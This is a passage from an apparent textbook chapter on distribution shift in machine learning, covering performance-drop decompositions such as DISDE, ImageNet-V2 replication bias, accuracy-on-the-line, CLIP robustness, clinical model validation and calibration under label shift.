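The team can't collect cases from $S$, so it approximates $S$ by weighting the cases it has. It pools equal numbers of inputs from the hospital and the clinic and trains a second classifier to predict which source each came from. For an input $x$, the ideal classifier gives a probability of $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ that it came from the clinic, which is proportional to the weight that makes the hospital's cases resemble $S$. Each clinic case is weighted by the probability that it came from the hospital. Ambiguous cases therefore count for more than cases the classifier labels correctly with high confidence. If the two samples differ in size, a standard correction adjusts the probabilities.

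The weights never exceed one, so a few rare cases can't dominate the average as they can with the density ratio. Half the clinic's patients have cataracts, compared with 10% of the hospital's. The ideal classifier gives a photograph of a cataract patient an 83% probability of coming from the clinic, and a clear photograph 36%. With these weights, 1,000 held-out cases are as informative as 889 equally weighted ones, compared with 360 for the full density ratio. The drawback is that 21% of the patients in $S$ have cataracts, which matches neither the hospital nor the clinic.

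All of this depends on a reasonably good classifier. Cai and colleagues recommend standard checks, such as whether the classifier's average probability matches the clinic's share of the pool. A team can estimate the part of the drop due to harder familiar cases without labels from the clinic, and so before any specialist has examined the new patients. Estimating the other two parts requires those labels.

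### The decomposition at three clinics

Suppose the hospital's validation accuracy is 92.5%, as in the earlier example, with 95% on clear photographs and 70% on cataract patients. One clinic has the equal mix. Another takes 20% of its images with the new scanner, on which the model turns out to be 60% accurate. A third has the hospital's mix of patients but follows a guideline that reverses the correct answer for a tenth of the clear photographs, all of which the model used to get right. With an ideal classifier and plenty of data, DISDE would give these results, in percentage points of accuracy:

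| Clinic | Harder familiar cases | Changed answers | Rare or unseen cases | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 2.6 | 0 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| New scanner | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| New guideline | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

The method isolates the guideline's effect perfectly, but it does not distinguish between the other two clinics. It puts most of the equal-mix clinic's drop under "rare or unseen cases", even though every kind of patient there was familiar and the hospital's data would have been enough to predict the whole drop. That category includes any input more common in deployment than in the shared distribution, whether the training data had a hundred examples of it or none.

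Cai and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the part as pooling infrequent inputs with unseen ones, and say that assigning an input to one input-related part or the other may not be meaningful. They also point out that the part for harder familiar cases uses the old answers, while the part for rare or unseen cases uses the new ones. They advise treating the two parts as qualitatively similar in practice.

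The split also depends on how $S$ is defined, and they list alternatives. If $s(x)$ were proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, the equal-mix clinic's ten points would split into 1.7 and 8.3. If it were proportional to $p(x) + q(x)$ wherever the two densities are within a factor of ten of each other, the points would split into 5 and 5. In their experiments, the general conclusions did not depend much on this choice.

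A team can separate new proportions from new kinds of input by looking directly at the classifier's probabilities. The probability is 83% for a cataract patient at the equal-mix clinic, which corresponds to the density ratio of 5 calculated earlier, but close to 100% for an image from the new scanner. If every image at a clinic came from the new scanner, there would be no shared distribution, so the decomposition would not exist. The decomposition also applies only to average losses, so it can't be used for macro F1 or worst-group accuracy.

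### Predicting employment from census data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on US census data from 2018, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They built each shift themselves and so knew which part of the drop ought to be large. The table shows the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points:

| Training data and deployment population | Harder familiar cases | Changed answers | Rare or unseen cases |
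|---|---|---|---|
| Only people up to 25, used on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, used on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| West Virginia without education, used in Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |

Most people aged 25 or under are still in school, so predicting their employment is fairly easy. A model trained only on them was 66% accurate on the general population. The decomposition attributed almost the entire drop to rare or unseen cases. When Cai and colleagues trained a new model on more people of all ages, accuracy rose to 73%.

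In the second test, the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, and accuracy on the general population was 69%. Reweighting the existing data raised it to 80%. Harder familiar cases accounted for a larger share of the drop than in the first test, which Cai and colleagues take as a sign that reweighting might be enough. But rare or unseen cases still accounted for more than twice as many points, as the equal-mix clinic example would suggest. A team that acted on the largest share would have paid for a survey of older people when it already had usable data on them.

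The large gain from reweighting may also be partly due to the model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree was at most two levels deep, and weights tend to affect a model this simple more than the large networks that Byrd and Lipton tested. We can't rank the two remedies by their final accuracies because their tests began with different training sets.

For the third test, Cai and colleagues left education out of the data and trained a model on people in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated, and the decomposition attributed most of the drop to changed answers. A missing variable can change the answers by making the correct probabilities differ between states for identical inputs. For example, if 75% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs in both states, people of a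 certain age, sex and marital status will have an employment rate of 55% in a state where 20% of them are graduates and 65% in a state where 60% are.

When Cai and colleagues added education to the data and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Retraining required no outcome data from Maryland. Concept shift of this kind depends on which variables the developers recorded. With education included, much of the difference between the states becomes a change in the inputs, which is easier to handle.

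These tests are good evidence that DISDE can recover a known cause, but weaker evidence that it works in ordinary deployments, where several causes may be mixed and nobody knows the true ones.

### Aligned features in satellite pictures

The decomposition can also use a network's features in place of its raw inputs. Cai and colleagues applied it in this form to the *WILDS* task of classifying land use in satellite pictures, with training pictures from before 2013 and deployment pictures from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with the adversarial method described earlier, which makes features from the two sources hard to tell apart. These are the parts of each drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

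| Training method | Harder familiar cases | Changed answers | Rare or unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

As intended, the adversarial method reduced the parts of the drop due to differences between the old and new features, from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the network was no more accurate on the later pictures, because the relation between features and correct labels now differed between the two periods, unlike under ordinary training.

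This can happen even if the land in the pictures has not changed. If the later pictures show more airports, for example, a network can make the two sets of features look alike only by giving some airports the features of something else. The result is a milder, measured version of the earlier example with tumours at two hospitals. It concerns one method on one dataset, but it shows why a small measured difference between feature distributions is not enough to conclude that a model will transfer.

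### Changed answers in tabular data

The next question is how often changed answers cause drops that nobody has engineered. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked at this in five datasets of census and traffic records. They applied DISDE to models built with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Among 169 pairs of training and deployment populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, changed answers accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases. (The paper's introduction puts the proportion at 80%.)

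The 169 pairs are far from independent, since many of them test a model from one state on each of the others. The paper also gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in its main settings, so it is unclear how many pairs had smaller drops. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than it looks, but the majority is so large that a more careful count would probably still find one.

Liu and colleagues also trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 combinations of settings, on seven selected shifts. The last column of the table shows how well a straight line predicts a model's deployment accuracy from its accuracy on the training population, with 1 meaning perfectly:

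| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed answers | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent move, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
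| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changes in the inputs were prominent in only one of the natural shifts that Liu and colleagues studied, so they constructed the shift in the last row by changing the age mix. In the two rows where input changes dominate, models that did better on the old population usually did better on the new one too. This relation is much weaker in the other five rows, although it doesn't weaken steadily as the share of changed answers rises. Choosing the model with the best validation score is therefore less dependable when the answers may have changed.

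These results should not be applied to pictures. An X-ray or a photograph usually contains most of what a specialist needs to label it, while a row in a census table leaves out much of what determines a person's income. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables explain why changed answers are so common in their data. Changed answers are not universal even in tables. In five popular datasets, models trained on the largest demographic group, such as white men, had close to the lowest achievable error rates on the smallest group. Liu and colleagues also caution that their data covers only economics and traffic.

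Liu and colleagues tried to find the missing variable for the model that predicts income in California and Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each population, weighted both towards the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. This was among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Guessing that language mattered in these jobs, they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota, so it repaired one particular shift but did not make the model robust in general. They present the exercise as an illustration of what such tools could do and don't claim that it is rigorous.

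Special training methods helped much less. Methods that rebalance the training data or impose fairness constraints showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost. Rebalancing could hardly have fixed most of these drops, because it changes how much each training example counts but not its label. Group DRO and related worst-case methods did well on some shifts and badly on others. Choosing settings on a small labelled sample from the new population substantially improved both the worst-case methods and the tree-based ones. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the study's retitled 2024 revision, reports that robust methods were no better than ordinary ones across 60,000 configurations. The type of model and the choice of settings mattered more than the set of distributions that the worst-case methods guarded against.

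### Which variables are responsible

Liu and colleagues had to guess that English was the missing variable. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims to make the search for responsible variables more systematic. The method first divides the drop among changes in baseline variables such as age and sex, changes in the remaining inputs given those variables, and changes in the answers. It then divides each of the last two parts among individual variables.

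The method scores a set of variables by how much a shift in those variables alone would explain. The score measures how much of the variation in the model's losses or gains, from one kind of case to another, such a shift would account for. A variable's share is its Shapley value, which is the average improvement in the score from adding it to every possible set of the others. The method also gives confidence intervals, which matter when labelled deployment data are scarce.

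One example is a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure, and most of the drop came from changed inputs. Comparing averages didn't show which inputs mattered, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups. The decomposition identified two diagnoses, a drug-induced or toxic condition and a mental or substance-use disorder in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, though explanations are easier to find plausible in hindsight.

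In the other example, a neural network predicted whether people had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of changed answers, and income contributed most. This broad diagnosis is more credible because Liu and colleagues had also attributed most of the drop between these two states to changed answers, using a different type of model and a different decomposition.

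Feng and colleagues' method averages the effect of changed answers over the deployment inputs and has no separate part for rare or unseen cases. Its statistical guarantees require a bounded density ratio, so it is a poor fit for the clinic with the new scanner. The share of the drop it assigns to each variable also depends on assumptions about how a shift in that variable would affect the others, because one can't tell from the data alone which variables cause which.

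A drop in average performance can hide a much larger drop in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore first looks for subgroups where performance has fallen unacceptably, then for variables whose shifts explain the fall.

### Performance plotted against similarity

Before adopting a clinical model, a hospital may commission external validation, which tests the model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. This usually produces a single score that combines patients who resemble those in the development data with patients who don't. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting performance at each level of similarity to the development data instead. This avoids having to decide in advance how different a patient must be to count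 as unfamiliar.

They measure similarity with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. They train it only on the development patients, so it tends to make larger errors on records unlike theirs. DISDE needs a new classifier for every pair of populations, but many hospitals can use the same autoencoder, and its owners can share it without sharing patients' records.

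Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the approach on 10,693 patients at five Dutch heart centres, using models that predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They held out each hospital in turn, developed a model on the other four, and sorted the held-out hospital's patients into ten equal groups by similarity. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival), so lower scores are better.

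Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at all five hospitals. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually and then jumped in the least similar tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that this model could still be used at the hospitals that developed it, provided something flags very unusual patients and withholds predictions for them.

The jump may be weaker evidence of a problem with the model than it seems. Hospital 4 had only roughly 78 deaths among 2,005 patients, an average of about eight per group. The Brier score also tends to be higher where deaths are more common, even if the predictions are equally good. A model that gives every patient the group's true death rate scores 0.029 if the rate is 3% and 0.09 if it is 10%. If the most unusual patients are also the sickest, part of the rise would occur even with a perfectly calibrated model.

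A similarity score can't detect changed answers, because it uses only the inputs. To check for them, Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted each held-out hospital's patients to resemble the development patients, then compared the model's performance on them with internal validation. This is close to the part of DISDE that measures changed answers, but it uses the development hospitals' patient mix instead of the shared one. For Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, most or all of the gap disappeared, which suggests that differences between patients had caused it. At Hospital 5, a larger gap remained, so either the model was overfitted or similar patients had different outcomes there. If outcomes differed, adding more patients of familiar kinds from the other four hospitals would do little to help.

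## How far accuracy has fallen in practice

Accuracy can fall by more than ten percentage points even when researchers try to keep everything about the data the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets described earlier by repeating the steps used to make the originals. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They estimated that the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field.

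### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

ImageNet's creators had collected candidate pictures of 1,000 kinds of object from sites such as Flickr, then paid crowdworkers to pick out the ones that showed the object. Recht and colleagues took new candidates from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They mixed in some of the original pictures, showed each picture to at least ten crowdworkers, and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. For each kind of object, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals.

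On the resulting test set, ImageNet-V2, the accuracy of the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, which, as explained earlier, is evidence against overuse of the old test set as the cause.

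Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, so they built two more test sets from the same candidates, using different rules for choosing pictures:

| Rule for choosing new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected of each kind | 93% | +2.1 points |

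They had checked all of these pictures by hand and removed any with wrong labels, so accuracy depends heavily on how many hard pictures a test set contains. But this doesn't explain the result for the matched pictures, which should have been no harder than the originals because they were matched to the originals' average selection frequency of 71%.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to the small number of crowdworkers who rated each image. It compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of ordinary coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one ordinary coin in a thousand will land heads every time, just like the trick coins, but only about half of its later flips will be heads.

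ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of selection, and the new candidates hadn't. When ten workers gave a candidate a high score, luck was therefore more likely to have contributed than when they gave the same score to an original. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues suppose that the true selection frequencies $s$ of the candidates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and those of the originals one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. Matching on the answers of $n$ workers then produces a test set with the distribution

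$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidate}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, it is as if 71% of the new pictures came from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered candidates.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture from both test sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures. Both averages are higher than before, probably because this team screened its workers. They also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

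They then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. This is the reweighting calculation from the cataract example, with selection frequency in place of patient group. Using the 40 workers' answers without correction reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two ways of correcting for the remaining noise gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points, the latter with a margin of 1.5 points.

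Even the crudest of these estimates halves the drop, so most of it came from a larger proportion of hard pictures, which is a shift within the support. The remainder could reflect other differences between the pictures, some overfitting to the old test set, or more selection bias, since the estimates don't, for instance, allow for some workers selecting pictures more readily than others. Overfitting can't be ruled out entirely, because it might have contributed about equally to every model's drop.

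The same mistake is easy to make elsewhere. If a clinic matches its patients to a hospital's by a single blood-pressure reading, the two groups' usual blood pressure could be quite different even though the recorded readings match perfectly.

### Accuracy on the line

Although accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2, the size of each model's fall was predictable from its original score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for this pattern across many datasets with more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of distributions, they plotted every model's accuracy under $Q$ against its accuracy under $P$. The points often fell close to a straight line, and the fit was best on a probit scale:

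$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P) + v.$$

Here $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are the two accuracies, $u$ and $v$ are constants for the pair of datasets, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probit scale stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so 84% and 97.7% are as far apart as 50% and 84%.

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
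|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects, new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Animals at new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animals at new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression and nearest neighbours followed the same line as large neural networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from $P$ moved it along the line but not off it. The Ben-David bound doesn't predict this. It can guarantee that two accuracies are close, but here they were far apart and one could still be predicted from the other.

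Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a classifier with skill $s$ is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the pictures gives an accuracy of

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on either test set is therefore a linear function of skill, so one accuracy is a linear function of the other:

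$$u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_P-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+1}}.$$

Suppose both variances are 3 and the average difficulty rises by 1. Then $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5$. A classifier with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, while one with 97.7% falls only to 93.3%. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is true. It assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers, so exceptions may appear when a shift affects something only some classifiers rely on.

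The line also gives a baseline for judging whether a model is unusually robust. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy under $Q$ minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its accuracy under $P$. Fitted to ordinary percentages, Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2 is $a_Q = 1.11\,a_P - 20.2$. A model with 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on the new pictures, so if it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 7 points. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), distinguishes effective robustness from relative robustness, which is any gain in accuracy under the shift. A model that improves on both test sets by moving up the line gains only relative robustness.

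A team can use such a line to forecast how well a new model will do on data from $Q$ without testing it on that data. But fitting the line requires scoring several older models on labelled cases from $Q$.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one for the tumour images in Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced it considerably, which fits the earlier evidence that staining matters.

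Some of the scatter may also come from the test set, which contains many similar squares cut from the same few slides. Miller and colleagues simulated this in CIFAR-10 by replacing varied test pictures with altered copies of a smaller number. This increased the scatter in the models' accuracies much more than doing the same to the training pictures.

The line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures ($R^2$ = 0.44). Real pictures vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. The noise was equally large in every direction, so it swamped those in which pictures normally vary little, and models may differ in how much they rely on those directions. When the team gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

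Models with better validation accuracy can even be less accurate in deployment. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this. A model can fit wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features, which does little harm until those features change. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers. Shortcut features can have the same effect, because the model relies on them instead of the more complex features that determine the answer.

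### Whether the benchmarks include harmful shifts

Better validation accuracy often brings better accuracy under shift, which is odd if shortcuts are as damaging as the Waterbirds results suggest. The background-only rule described earlier would score 95% on validation, beating a classifier that used only the bird's shape and scored 90% everywhere. But it would do much worse than that classifier once the pairing of birds and backgrounds reversed.

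In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that popular benchmarks show a line because they don't contain shifts of this kind. Ordinary training often scores best on them, which would be surprising if its shortcuts had stopped working. An earlier paper on the same question, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a reliable test: the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong positive line.

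Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it is used to test. Satellite pictures from later years are a reasonable test of how a satellite model's accuracy will change over time, and a linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new pictures is useful evidence about that change. But if the shortcuts in the old pictures still work in the new ones, accuracy on the new pictures is poor evidence that a new training method protects against shortcuts. The argument therefore weakens the case for "just improve validation accuracy" as general advice, but it doesn't show how often higher validation accuracy leads to harmful drops in accuracy in real deployments.

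A benchmark's average accuracy may also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches a test set for subsets where higher in-distribution accuracy does not go with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. A search through enough test cases could probably turn up some exceptions by chance, but the pictures within these subsets have meaningful content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

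### Shifts that change which model is best

A team choosing among several models can tolerate a drop in accuracy if the best model stays the best. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this on biological data. They trained small neural networks with 48 combinations of settings, then ranked them by validation loss and by loss on the deployment data. They repeated this with new data splits and new sets of networks. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

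| Prediction task | Deployment data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties of molecules | Random, structurally new or deliberately mismatched molecules | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cells to drugs | Drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Fitness of amylase variants | Mutations in different positions | 0.01 |
| Fitness of variants in a protein's core | Variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

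In one of the molecular tasks, predicting how easily a molecule passes through a layer of cells, the chosen network's average error rose from 0.351 on randomly held-out molecules to 0.432 on molecules with new core structures. Validation was still a fair guide to which networks were better.

For the protein core, choosing a network by validation was almost no better than choosing one at random. The chosen network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.320 with the variants' true fitness, compared with 0.312 for a random choice. The better networks available were typically four times as wide as those with the best validation scores, with about twice the learning rate and less regularization. Every deployment variant was fitter than the fittest training variant, so the validation data could not test the extrapolation required.

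Nagarsekar and colleagues tried to choose networks by a property of the trained network itself, such as how sharply its training loss curves around the final settings, but none of their measures did this reliably. One measure that appeared to beat validation in all 20 repetitions on amylase was mostly choosing networks that had collapsed and gave nearly the same answer for every variant. In 18 of those repetitions, no network that passed a check for collapse did better than always predicting the training average.

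The study covers only small networks with simple descriptions of molecules and proteins, so large pretrained biological models may behave differently. In Liu and colleagues' census results, the line's $R^2$ ranged from 0.04 to 0.84. Together, the two studies suggest that the near-perfect lines for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are less typical than they seemed in 2021.

### What CLIP changed

In 2021, CLIP landed well above the line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under natural shifts. It was trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that this "zero-shot" use reduced the gap between the two accuracies by up to 75%.

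CLIP differed from earlier models in its training data, its use of captions and its loss function, so any of these could have explained its greater robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied them separately and found that dataset size, captions and the loss function explained little or none of it. Replacing ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a set of captioned Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also notes that CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions are not robust to these shifts. This is fairly direct evidence that the training pictures are the cause, since those models still used captions and CLIP's training method.

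*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes an apparent counterexample, a study in which models trained with captions did better than models trained on pictures alone, provided the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. But that study measured how well the models could be adapted to new tasks, so its finding could be correct even if the training pictures explain most of the zero-shot robustness.

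Part of CLIP's advantage may come from not having been trained on ImageNet. A model trained on ImageNet benefits from that dataset's quirks when it is tested there and loses the benefit on other datasets, whereas CLIP has no such benefit to lose. Consistent with this, *Interpreting CLIP* reports an earlier finding that CLIP models are not significantly more robust than others when robustness is measured relative to performance on YFCC instead of ImageNet. Effective robustness therefore depends on which dataset is treated as in-distribution.

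Miller and colleagues saw something similar without CLIP when they used models trained only on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 pictures directly. These models lost some accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Because the ImageNet models had not been trained on CIFAR-10, their remaining drop suggests that the new pictures were harder for them. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, pretrained models were more accurate on both test sets but returned to the ordinary line. Miller and colleagues also describe parallel work in which fine-tuning raised accuracy and gradually eliminated effective robustness. A team that adapts a broadly trained model to its own data may therefore lose some of the robustness it expected.

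For the animal photographs, fine-tuned ImageNet models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than the wildlife cameras do, which would help at new cameras. For satellite pictures, which are all taken from above, the same pretraining produced no new line. The viewpoint explanation is only a conjecture, but it fits the idea that diverse training data helps when it includes the variation the model will meet in deployment.

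The earlier doubt about whether test pictures are unfamiliar to models trained on web collections also applies to CLIP. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises it about tests based on picture style. If CLIP's training data already contained those styles, part of its success is a real gain for anyone whose inputs are now covered, but is little evidence of how it would handle inputs that its training data still lacks.

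### Sepsis alerts and chest X-rays

The best-known drop in hospitals involves a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

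A different rate of sepsis at Michigan can't explain the lower AUROC by itself. AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. The patients within each group may have differed from those in the development data, or the relation between their records and sepsis may have changed. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how the two evaluations defined sepsis and which scores they counted. Separating these causes with a method like DISDE would have required the development data as well as Michigan's. The result is for the version of the model in use at the time, not for current ones.

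Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.93 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.82 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.75 to 0.89, because few of the patients there had pneumonia.

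About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by source alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. Recognizing the hospital could therefore account for most of a network's improvement over chance at an AUROC of 0.93, but it doesn't help rank patients within a third hospital.

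Mukundan and colleagues cite this study as an example of shortcut learning. It also shows a danger in the otherwise sensible practice of pooling data from several hospitals. If the disease is much more common at one of them, a model can raise its pooled validation score by identifying which hospital each case came from. Computing AUROC within each hospital removes that advantage.

### Heart-valve patients at five hospitals

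In 2026, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found more mixed results at five Dutch heart centres. Their models for predicting death after a heart-valve procedure did worse at four of the five held-out hospitals than in internal validation, but not at the fifth, Hospital 2.

At Hospital 5, where reweighting the patients did not close the gap, surgeons reached the heart through an artery in the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals. Those four hospitals still had about 1,000 patients treated by other routes, or 11% of their total. Hospital 5 therefore had four times the share of a familiar kind of patient, and reweighting should be able to correct for this part of the change.

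Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects changed answers. After matching, the death rate was 2.8% at Hospital 5 and 3.4% in the development data, so similar patients may have been less likely to die at Hospital 5. The evidence for this is weak, because Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths and the difference of 0.6 points is less than one and a half standard errors. A lower death rate also tends to improve the Brier score, so it can't by itself explain why the model did worse.

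At Hospital 2, too, error rose as patients' records became less similar to the development data. The hospital's overall score held up partly because it had relatively few unfamiliar patients, meaning those whose records were less similar to the development data than the records of 90% of the development patients.

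## Confidence when the distribution shifts

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence drops with it, because a clinic can then send the low-confidence cases to a specialist. But a shift can make confidence stop matching accuracy, even if every input resembles the training data and overall accuracy goes up.

### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a disease. A model flags a fifth of all patients as diseased with 80% confidence and clears the rest with 95% confidence, and it is perfectly calibrated. A clinic then uses it on a population where only 2% have the disease, though diseased patients look the same as at the hospital and so do healthy ones. This is a pure label shift. For every 1,000 patients:

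| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 65 |
| Of those, diseased | 160 (80%) | 16 (25%) |
| Patients cleared | 800 | 935 |
| Of those, healthy | 760 (95%) | 931 (99.6%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 94.7% |
| Average confidence | 92% | 94.0% |

At the clinic, the model still gives 80% confidence to each flagged patient, but three quarters of them are healthy. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single patient. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which combine the evidence in the photograph with the disease rate at the hospital. Only the disease rate has changed, so

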